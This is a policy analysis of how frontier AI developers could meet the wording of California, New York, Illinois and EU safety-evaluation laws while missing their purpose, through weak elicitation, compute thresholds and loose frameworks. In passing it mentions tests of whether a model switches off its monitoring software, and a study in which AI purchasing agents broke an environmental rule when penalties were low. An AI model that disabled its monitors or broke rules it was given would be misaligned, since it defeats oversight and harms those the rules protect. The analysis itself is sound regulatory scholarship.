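# Creative compliance by AI developers facing mandated safety evaluations

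## What the laws ask of AI developers, and what creative compliance is

Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act, require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to assess whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a very large cyberattack, and to report their findings. Under all four laws, the developer does most of the testing itself or chooses who does it. A developer could therefore comply with the wording of the law and still miss a danger, or find one and leave it in place. Scholars of regulation use the term *creative compliance* for arranging one's conduct to fit the wording of a rule while escaping its intended effect. They have documented it for decades in taxation and company accounts. AI developers have had binding duties of this kind only since August 2025, so their compliance record is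 short.

### Safety evaluations and elicitation

A *safety evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators use it to judge whether the model could cause serious harm. To test ability, they might tell the model to break into a copy of a company's network, or ask it what someone growing a dangerous virus would need to know. To test tendencies, they watch how the model behaves when it works alone, for example whether it switches off the software that monitors it.

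Developers normally set a threshold beforehand, a level of dangerous ability at which they promise to act. If a model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary protections. If the model crosses it, the developer has committed to stronger safeguards, such as filters that block answers about weapons, or tighter security around the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run). The developer may have to delay release until those safeguards work. It also reports the result, usually in a *system card* published with the model. A low score is therefore worth money to the developer, mostly because avoiding a delay can gain it weeks on competitors.

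A model's score depends partly on *elicitation*, the effort evaluators put into drawing out its best performance. They can improve the instructions, supply a web browser or a programming environment, allow more time or more attempts, or train the model further on similar tasks. They can also test a version without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. This matters a great deal in biology and hacking, because a model that refuses every question about toxins scores zero even if it knows the answers.

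The effect can be large. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each hacking task on any attempt. Evaluators who allow one attempt per task will record a score of about 20 per cent. Evaluators who allow ten, and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, will record about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰, if the attempts are independent). With a threshold at 50 per cent, the model passes as safe under the first procedure and counts as dangerous under the second, even though both scores are accurate. There is also no neutral number of attempts to choose. Ten is realistic for an attacker who can fail unnoticed, but much less so for someone in a laboratory who loses a month with every failure.

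Weak elicitation also nearly always makes a model look safer than it is. When a model succeeds at a task, evaluators know it has the capability, but when it fails, they know only that they did not get it to succeed with the effort they made.

### Who must do what, and from when

The state laws use mostly the same terms. Each applies above a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation counted in operations. Each puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", meaning companies above the threshold that also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each centres on a *safety framework*, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them.

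| Law | Who | Main duties | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Write, publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments and their results with each new model; send the state regular summaries on risks from internal use; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
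| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, with room for the EU's AI Office to add or exempt models | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents. The Code adds a framework, a report on each model to the AI Office, and outside evaluators | 2 August 2025; AI Office can enforce from 2 August 2026 |
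| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with a more detailed framework, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration with a state office | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit of compliance | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the other two states follow, covers only a narrow set of severe harms. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,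 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code covers similar risks and adds harmful manipulation.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

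Both of the newer state laws are close to taking effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Registration is already open in New York, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many of the substantive duties do not begin until 2028.

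Federal testing is formally voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, The Information, November 2026). Without that information, outsiders cannot compare developers' conduct with the framework's terms.

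Massachusetts may go further than any state so far. On 24 July 2026, its Senate passed an economic development package with AI rules attached (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). According to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026), those rules would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. An amendment Senator Rush offered the day before the vote shows what this could involve (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026). Outside evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models and examine each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. They would then publish a report stating, among other things, whether they disagree with the developer's own account of the risk.

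The House version of the package has no such provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and were still working on it on 3 December; it lapses if the chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn. Anthropic has split from Google and OpenAI over the proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

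### A duty to have a plan, and a duty to test

The state laws in the table do not impose a safety test. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that addresses ten topics. These include how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capability, how it applies safeguards in response, how it uses third parties, and how it reviews all this before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer sets its own thresholds, and no provision names a test, sets a passing score or fixes a minimum level of elicitation.

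Several developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, and could revise or ignore them without legal consequences. Under SB 53, a developer that departs from its framework breaks the law, and one that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor will also report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's framework and reporting duties. The auditor's remit does not include assessing whether the model is safe.

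In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in the wrong methods, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. Their solution, which they believe is also California's, is to let the companies that hold most of the expertise design their own practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and give public bodies the power to check. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

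New York's law is slightly more prescriptive than California's. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, which the New York State Senate (2026) lists as active, would go much further by having a state office set minimum standards for the frameworks. The bill suggests that the existing act does not contain such standards.

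The EU rules differ in kind because they make evaluation itself a legal duty. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The Code lists what evaluators need to do this properly: enough staff and computing power, information about how the developer built the model, and, where appropriate, versions with minimal guardrails. It recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. These provisions bear directly on elicitation, and the ten topics in SB 53 include nothing equivalent. The developer still picks most of the tasks, judges how much effort is adequate and decides what level of risk is acceptable, though it must justify that last decision to the AI Office.

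So a European developer that runs no evaluation violates the text of the law, but a Californian developer that runs a weak one may well comply if it had already published a framework in which it committed to nothing better.

### Four ways to respond to a law

The standard account of creative compliance comes from Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law who interviewed lawyers, accountants, regulators and business people about tax avoidance and creative accounting. In *When compliance is not the solution but the problem*, McBarnet (2001) distinguishes four responses to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance), some complain but pay anyway (capitulative compliance), and some invent expenses or hide cash (non-compliance). People with enough money or know-how can instead have lawyers rework the legal form of their affairs until the tax no longer seems to apply. This is creative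 compliance, and it appeals to taxpayers because they can defend it as perfectly legal.

Her clearest example is a device that British companies used in the 1980s to keep debts out of their published accounts. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries in its accounts. The Companies Act 1985 defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So the parent would set up a new company, keep exactly half the shares and give the other half to its bank. Parent and bank each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The new company was therefore not legally a subsidiary, even though the parent won every vote. The parent could then borrow heavily through it and keep the debt out of the group's accounts.

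McBarnet argues that arrangements like this take deliberate legal effort and an attitude that treats the law as material to work on rather than as a policy to carry out, so loose drafting alone does not produce them. Precise rules can make the effort easier, because a sharp definition shows exactly what falls outside it. Some British financial firms, for instance, paid part of their staff's salaries as bonuses in shares, because shares were exempt from national insurance, a payroll levy. When the law changed to cover payment in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine, which was as easy to convert into cash but not traded on such an exchange.

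Her categories apply fairly well to AI. Suppose a developer's framework promises an assessment of biological risk before each release. A committed developer tries hard to find out what its model can do. A capitulative developer lobbies against the law and complains about the cost but runs the same tests, and its reluctance makes no legal difference. A non-compliant developer releases the model without the assessment. A creative developer defines "assessment" so loosely in its framework that testing a model trained to refuse, with one attempt per question and no tools, is enough. It then runs that test, records a low score and publishes the score accurately.

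### What creative compliance is not

The same low score could come about in other ways, and the differences matter for what a regulator should do about it.

A developer whose system card reports ten attempts per question when the evaluators allowed one has lied, which is fraud. SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The word "misleading" leaves less room for creative compliance. A developer that publishes an accurate score from a weak test, and lets readers take it for the limit of the model's ability, may already be breaking the law, though only a court could settle that. McBarnet likewise argues that the legality of a tax scheme is only a claim until somebody contests it, and often nobody does. Even schemes that lose in court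 usually escape the stigma of fraud, which is part of what the client pays for. She also warns that the line between creative compliance and fraud can blur, and cites the Australian tax commissioner's remark that some aggressive arrangements were edging towards the fraudulent.

Open breach is simpler to identify than creative compliance because it takes no theory of the law's purpose. A developer that skips a test it promised in its framework, or publishes no report, has failed to meet the law's wording.

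Honest error is harder to distinguish from creative compliance, because the published documents may look identical. A fault in the testing software, or a team that did not know how much better the model performs with a particular tool, will produce the same low score as a deliberate choice. The direction of the errors is also a poor guide to motive here. In many fields innocent mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth, but weak elicitation lowers scores whatever the motive, so even careful and well-meaning evaluators will tend to err in the developer's favour. Telling the cases apart requires evidence of what people inside the company knew, or a second measurement by someone with no stake in the result.

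Legitimate flexibility is the most contestable of these related concepts. The laws deliberately leave choices to developers. A developer that replaces an old test with a harder one because every recent model passes the old one is doing what the legislators hoped for. The EU's Code also lets a signatory go without outside evaluators for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, and a company that relies on this for a minor update is not evading its obligations. The legitimacy of a choice depends on whether it still serves the rule's *purpose*, meaning the result the rule was made to bring about, and not just its wording.

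That depends on which law applies. SB 53's legislative findings state an intent "to create more transparency", and add that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. A developer that publishes a weak framework, follows it, and says plainly how little it tested has arguably fulfilled the statute's purpose, since anyone can read the document and see that it is weak. Calling this creative compliance would hold the developer to a safety standard that the legislature did not enact. The same developer would fall short of the purpose of the AI Act, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks. The concern in California is therefore mostly conduct that leaves readers less informed than they believe they are, while in Europe it also includes completing the steps of an assessment without learning much from it.

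A motive to keep scores low does not prove that AI developers act on it, and the laws are too new to have produced much of an enforcement record. Older industries have longer records, which offer some evidence of how AI developers might behave. Car makers faced a fixed public test of their exhaust emissions, many banks calculate their required capital with their own statistical models, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Each arrangement shares a feature with the rules for AI, and in each, researchers or regulators eventually found a way to compare what firms reported with what was true.

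## Theories of why firms meet a rule's wording and miss its purpose

Theories of creative compliance differ most over how deliberate it is. McBarnet describes it as skilled legal work by people who know what the law is for. Economists can explain much the same behaviour by ordinary incentives, and research led by the sociologist Lauren Edelman traced something similar to employers and judges who may not have noticed it happening. Regulators need to know which account fits, because punishing bad faith does little if firms are not acting in bad faith.

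### Three places to look for a way round

McBarnet argues that creative compliance requires law whose meaning is arguable, an attitude that treats the law as material to work on, and enough money or expertise to work on it. Arguable law is nearly always available, because legislators compromise, make drafting mistakes and cannot foresee everything. The largest AI developers clearly have the money. So on her account, whether they comply creatively depends mostly on their attitude, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

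Lawyers who take this attitude look for gaps in the law, where they can argue that nothing forbids what the client is doing. When Britain moved to charge value added tax (VAT) on domestic fuel, some institutions, including university residences, sold their boilers to a separate company and left them in the basement. The company paid VAT on the fuel, reclaimed it as a business, and sold the hot water back to the institution. Because water carried no VAT, neither the company nor the institution bore the tax.

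Advisers also look for exemptions and reshape a client's activity to fit one. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives the example of Japanese whalers, who killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

McBarnet argues that precise definitions and thresholds give firms the most opportunity for creative compliance. Her example is the *orphan subsidiary*, a half-owned company that British firms used to hide debts and structured to fall just outside the Companies Act 1985's definition of a subsidiary.

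Officials' insistence on the wording of the rules contributed a good deal to the use of orphan subsidiaries. In a 1981 case, directors of Argyll Foods were convicted of including in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired. They argued that they already controlled the company in substance and that the accounts would not give a true picture without it. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Firms with orphan subsidiaries could then say that the law required them to leave these companies out of their accounts.

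Parliament replied in 1989 with a much broader definition, which covered any entity in which the parent had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. Legislators deliberately refused to define those terms further. Companies responded by forming joint ventures, each owned equally with a partner. Each partner claimed that neither was in control, and the venture stayed out of both companies' accounts.

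Yew and colleagues apply a similar scheme to the EU AI Act. They call the behaviour *avoision*, a blend of avoidance and evasion, and sort it by whether a firm tries to escape the Act's scope, qualify for an exemption, or land in a more lightly regulated category. A firm might, for example, put a human reviewer between its AI system and the people affected, then argue that the system has no real autonomy and falls outside the Act's definition. The reviewer may accept whatever the system recommends. Nearly all their cases are hypothetical, as they acknowledge, because the Act is too new for anyone to have documented much avoision. Their scheme is useful for finding weak points in the Act, but it gives little evidence of how often firms will use them.

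Evidence on attitudes inside AI companies is limited. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners rated regulatory requirements by effort and impact. They rated human oversight and transparency fairly highly, but placed risk management and technical documentation among the high-effort, low-impact duties. The paper warns that people who experience a duty as box-ticking will treat it that way. Such box-ticking is quite different from the inventiveness of McBarnet's lawyers, though both could produce the same superficial risk assessment. However, workshop ratings do not show how people behave at work.

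### What the cosmetic route costs

Creative compliance can pay even when a firm is not sure of winning in court. In an invented example, a developer can spend $10 million to properly fix a dangerous weakness in its model, or $2 million on a cosmetic change that arguably meets the rule. The regulator has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the cosmetic change, and the penalty is $30 million. If the case goes to court, the developer's claim to have complied has a 40 per cent chance of failing.

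| Route | Cost now | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fix | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cosmetic change, arguable claim | 2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 6 | 8 |
| Cosmetic change, plain breach | 2 | 0.5 | 15 | 17 |

The same regulator with the same penalty deters a plain breach but not an arguable one. To deter the arguable breach, the penalty would have to rise above 40, or the chance of detection above 67 per cent, or the chance of the claim failing in court above 53 per cent. A court could also make the losing developer pay for the real fix on top of the penalty. That would raise the expected cost of the cosmetic route to exactly 10, and the developer would have no financial reason to prefer either route.

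The table may still make enforcement look stronger than it is, since McBarnet argues that a respectable legal case protects a firm from sanctions as well as stigma, even when the firm loses. If courts halved the penalty for such firms, cosmetic compliance would cost only 5.

Yew and colleagues make the same argument about the AI Act without doing the calculation. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, so firms have a reason to avoid the Act's requirements. They also have a reason not to break it openly, because its heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue. Meeting the letter of the Act but not its substance lets a firm avoid both the compliance costs and the fines.

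It is unclear whether firms actually decide by this cost comparison. Some indirect evidence comes from Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), who in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* gave AI purchasing agents an environmental regulation and a list of vendors on which certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by 46 percentage points across models. Some models treated the regulation as binding however the researchers worded it, while others violated it when penalties were low. The cost comparison therefore predicts the behaviour of some agents well and others badly. Companies may well vary too, but language models are a poor stand-in for company decision-makers, and the agents that failed bought from uncertified suppliers without needing to argue that this met the regulation's wording.

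### Rules that fix a result and leave the means free

Some kinds of rule make it easier than others to satisfy the wording alone. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) defines a *performance standard* as one that specifies the outcome a firm must achieve and lets the firm decide how. The standard can be tight, such as requiring a railway to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track, or loose, such as requiring it to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard. Either way, the railway can choose the cheapest method, and the rule does not become obsolete when someone invents a better method.

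Performance-based regulation, which lets firms choose how to meet a standard, works only if the regulator can measure the outcome. Coglianese and Nash argue in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that such rules can be only as effective as the tests behind them. A firm can choose methods that work only on the test, as diesel engine makers did when they programmed engines to run cleaner in the official test than on the road. *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017), a longer study of that industry, concludes that flexibility makes this kind of innovation easier and may even invite it. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese distinguishes this behavior from fraud and compares it to "teaching to the test", since the firm satisfies the letter of the standard in whatever way suits it best.

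Measurement is especially hard when a standard depends on a prediction. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead contrast smokestack emissions, which a device can monitor continuously, with the safety of a nuclear plant, which regulators may judge from computer simulations. AI safety evaluations are closer to the nuclear case. Evaluators watch a model attempt laboratory tasks and infer what an attacker could do with it. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether the inference was right.

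The state AI laws also let developers choose their own tests, which engine makers could not do. The Environmental Protection Agency wrote the emissions test, so a manufacturer that didn't want to meet it had to find a way around it. A Californian AI developer that has chosen lenient tests has less need for a workaround.

### Measured and unmeasured work

A test can also distort behaviour when nobody is trying to get round it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to drill the basic skills being tested and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests do not measure.

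Their formal version involves a homeowner and a building contractor. The contractor divides attention between careful work, *t*₁, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, *t*₂, which the homeowner can measure. How burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and the contractor is content to put in some effort without a bonus. If *t*₁ is zero, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, even if it is finished on time.

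If the homeowner pays a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to favour speed or care and will divide effort between them as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, only time spent on finishing sooner earns extra money, so the contractor moves all the effort to that measured task and the job becomes worthless. The best contract therefore contains no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and even if the contractor does not mind risk.

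For an AI developer, the measured task is to score low on listed dangers, which lets it release the model, and the unmeasured task is to search for dangers that nobody has listed. The theory predicts that attaching more money to the scores will draw staff away from the search. But there are two reasons not to conclude that regulators should drop the tests. First, the prediction depends on the tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when doing one task makes the other easier, and better tools for running official tests probably do make other searches easier. Second, a developer with no tests to pass would still earn more by releasing sooner, whereas the contractor on a fixed fee has no such temptation.

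Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on job design seems easier to apply to AI developers. They find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A developer could give the open-ended search to a separate team whose pay and standing do not depend on whether a model ships on time.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI providers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each provider has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. The evaluator's benchmarks (standard tests with published scores) weight those abilities differently than consumers do. Over 40 rounds, providers learn which investments raise their scores, and gaps open between the scores and how well the models serve their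 users, even though no one programmed the providers to cheat.

The researchers then asked whether secret tests, a natural remedy for teaching to the test, would help. In runs where language models made the providers' decisions, replacing public benchmarks with private ones shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. One of the three was Clinical Reasoning, which mostly measures knowledge. Its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where providers had already invested heavily, so their scores rose but their models were no more useful to clinicians.

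The simulation shows that, under its assumptions, keeping a test secret can backfire if the secret version measures the wrong thing. It cannot show how often that happens, since the researchers chose the scoring weights, and they say that it does not predict any real market. In runs with fixed decision rules, the change in scoring weights accounted for at least 93 per cent of the effect, so the finding is more about how evaluators construct private tests than about how firms react to them. The simulation also differs from testing for dangerous abilities, because its providers want high scores, while a developer facing such tests benefits from low ones. Dave and colleagues say others could use the same model to run experiments on transparency laws such as SB 53 and on audits of safety commitments.

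### When firms' procedures come to define the law

Edelman's theory concerns what happens after firms have settled on a way to comply. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and special compliance offices. Some worked and many did little, but they spread until lawyers and judges began to treat their existence as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. Edelman calls it *legal endogeneity* when the firms subject to a law end up shaping its meaning. Such measures are *symbolic compliance* when they display attention to the law but do little to achieve its aim.

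Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures, inferring non-discrimination from a procedure without seriously examining whether it worked. In one case, the employer's harassment policy required the employee to complain to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this flaw but still ruled for the employer.

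Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to test whether judicial deference was associated with case outcomes. By 1999, deference appeared in over 35 per cent of district court opinions. The odds that an employee won anything were about two-thirds lower for each procedure a judge deferred to without examining it. The reduction was nearly the same when a judge examined a procedure and found it adequate.

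Judges may have decided for the employer first and then cited the procedures as justification. Krieger and colleagues cannot rule this out from written opinions. They point out that the association remained after controlling for judges' politics, and that it held in a type of ruling where judges are not allowed to draw inferences in the employer's favour, which makes conscious strategy less likely. I find this evidence suggestive but not decisive.

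The theory fits the EU's duty to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods better than it fits California's requirement for safety frameworks. California's legislature imposed that requirement itself, so no judge has to be persuaded that having a framework counts as compliance. In the EU, if every large developer allowed its models one attempt per question, a court might come to accept that as the state of the art, although the Code's list of what evaluators need would make this harder. In the invented figures above, a court used to weak industry practice might reject the developer's claim only 20 per cent of the time, which would reduce the cost of the cosmetic route from 8 to 5.

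Firms can influence the rules before courts interpret them. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI companies use evaluations to present themselves as the technical authorities and steer lawmakers towards voluntary standards. They cite Anthropic's response to an earlier Californian bill, in which the company argued against legislating too prescriptively because evaluation science was immature. Yew and Judge do not claim that the evaluations are ineffective. An argument that serves a company's interests can still be right, and researchers with no models to sell have also warned against fixing evaluation methods in law too early.

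### The case for using a rule's flexibility

Many people would say most of this is how regulation is supposed to work. Coglianese himself writes in The Regulatory Review that there is "nothing intrinsically wrong" with firms minimising the cost of meeting a standard. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, says that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules that dictate the method, because they let firms choose how to comply. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), which criticises current AI regulation, likewise treats firms' strategic responses as rational adaptation to competition and scarce resources.

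The objection is stronger when a rule's purpose is unclear. A company can read the wording before it acts, but it can only guess which purpose an official will later have in mind. The AI Act is meant both to protect people and to promote innovation, so a developer that skips an expensive precaution could claim to be serving one of its aims. McBarnet reports that lawyers and accountants also complain that enforcing purposes makes the law uncertain and retrospective, and gives officials too much discretion. The Argyll directors were convicted for following what they took to be the substance of the law, which is the kind of outcome companies fear.

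Commentators on the diesel cases divided along these lines. An Independent Institute article argues that the engine makers met the agency's standards on the agency's own test, and that officials then sued them for it. *Taking Enforcement on its Own Terms* replies that the lawsuits were ordinary enforcement, not a covert way of making new rules.

I think the objection succeeds against punishing firms for missing a purpose they could not reasonably have identified. It is much weaker when applied to arrangements like the orphan subsidiary. A parent that owns exactly half of a company and gives its own directors two votes each has understood the purpose of the accounting rules well enough to design around it, so it can hardly claim that the purpose was unclear.

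AI evaluations will rarely be so clear-cut, because a developer may test weakly just to save time and money. A developer that allowed ten attempts per question, disliked the result and then reported a new run with only one attempt has plainly worked against the purpose of the test, but readers could not tell this from the published score.

A rule may need changing even when nobody deserves blame. American regulators required child-resistant containers for medicines, and manufacturers supplied them. Many adults also struggled to open the containers, so some left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open them.

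## Reading the AI rules for gaps, exceptions and thresholds

The lawyers McBarnet studied looked for gaps, exemptions and exact thresholds, and the AI laws contain all three. Reading the laws shows what conduct would satisfy their wording but not their purpose. It does not show that any developer has behaved that way, and the avoidance schemes described here are hypothetical.

### A line drawn in computation

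The state laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), legislators wanted to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it. Computation suits that purpose fairly well, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

The count includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, *reinforcement learning* (training in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. If it uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the first run and 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above the threshold even though neither stage is on its own.

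Using one model to teach another might work better. A developer could train a very large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, keep it inside the company, and use it to write training material for a smaller model that takes only 5 × 10²⁵. The smaller model may pick up much of the larger one's ability. SB 53's definition does not mention computation used to produce training material, so the developer could argue that the smaller model falls outside the law. The EU's position is a little tighter. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law) counts computation used to generate synthetic data towards the total, but does not clearly count the computation used to train the larger model.

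Ordinary efficiency is a bigger problem for the threshold than any scheme of this kind. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold.

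Nothing in the disclosure suggests that Anthropic kept its computation down to avoid the law. Training is expensive, so every developer tries to get more out of each operation. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train this year, and better methods halve that number every year. In two years, training a model with the same ability will take 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the new model won't count as a "frontier model" in California, though it will be just as dangerous.

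A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but its framework and release reports have to cover only its frontier models. It could therefore owe a full report on its largest model and none on a cheaper one that is nearly as capable. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk also refers to the developer's frontier models. The law encourages companies to report critical incidents involving other models but does not require it.

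Efficiency also makes it easier for developers to stay below the threshold deliberately, and harder to identify when they do. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could trim it to 9.9 × 10²⁵ and probably lose very little performance. Outsiders could not distinguish this from an efficient training method, and they may not even know whether a model is above the threshold. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high.

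The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times lower than California's. If the compute needed to train a given model halved every year, the EU's threshold would take a little over three years longer to become obsolete. The AI Office can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so developers have less reason to trim a training run to avoid the Act. California has no such power over individual models. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions so that they still cover frontier models. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

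On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers and help their better-funded competitors, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He compared it with about 10²⁷ for leading models, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that some leading models are much closer to the proposed threshold. The state laws also spare small companies by applying their main duties only above $500 million in revenue. A legislature could lower the compute threshold and keep this revenue test.

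The revenue test also has weak points. It uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the main duties will not apply until January 2028 to a company whose annual sales first pass $500 million in 2027. They may not apply at all to a start-up with billions in investment but few customers. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold simply by setting up a subsidiary. It could instead train its models through a joint venture owned equally with an investor. Each partner could then claim that neither was in control, as British companies did with their joint ventures.

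Limits based on a measure of ability instead of computation would have different gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects gains from better methods. In response, Kaplan pointed out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer facing a limit on loss alone could stop pretraining early and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

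### New models, updates and internal use

Once a model is covered, the developer's duties depend on events such as the model's release. The events that trigger duties under California's rules differ from those in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025).

| Event | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
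| Release of a new model | Public report before or at release | Full risk assessment before release; report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts the developer's good faith and has an interim report |
| Update to a released model | New public report if the model is "substantially modified" | Updated report if the change materially undermines the case that the risk is acceptable; for the most capable models, normally every six months in any case |
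| Use only inside the company | Confidential summaries of risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Lighter evaluations during development; no model report until the model goes on the market |
| Theft of a model's weights with no resulting injury | No report required | Report within five days |

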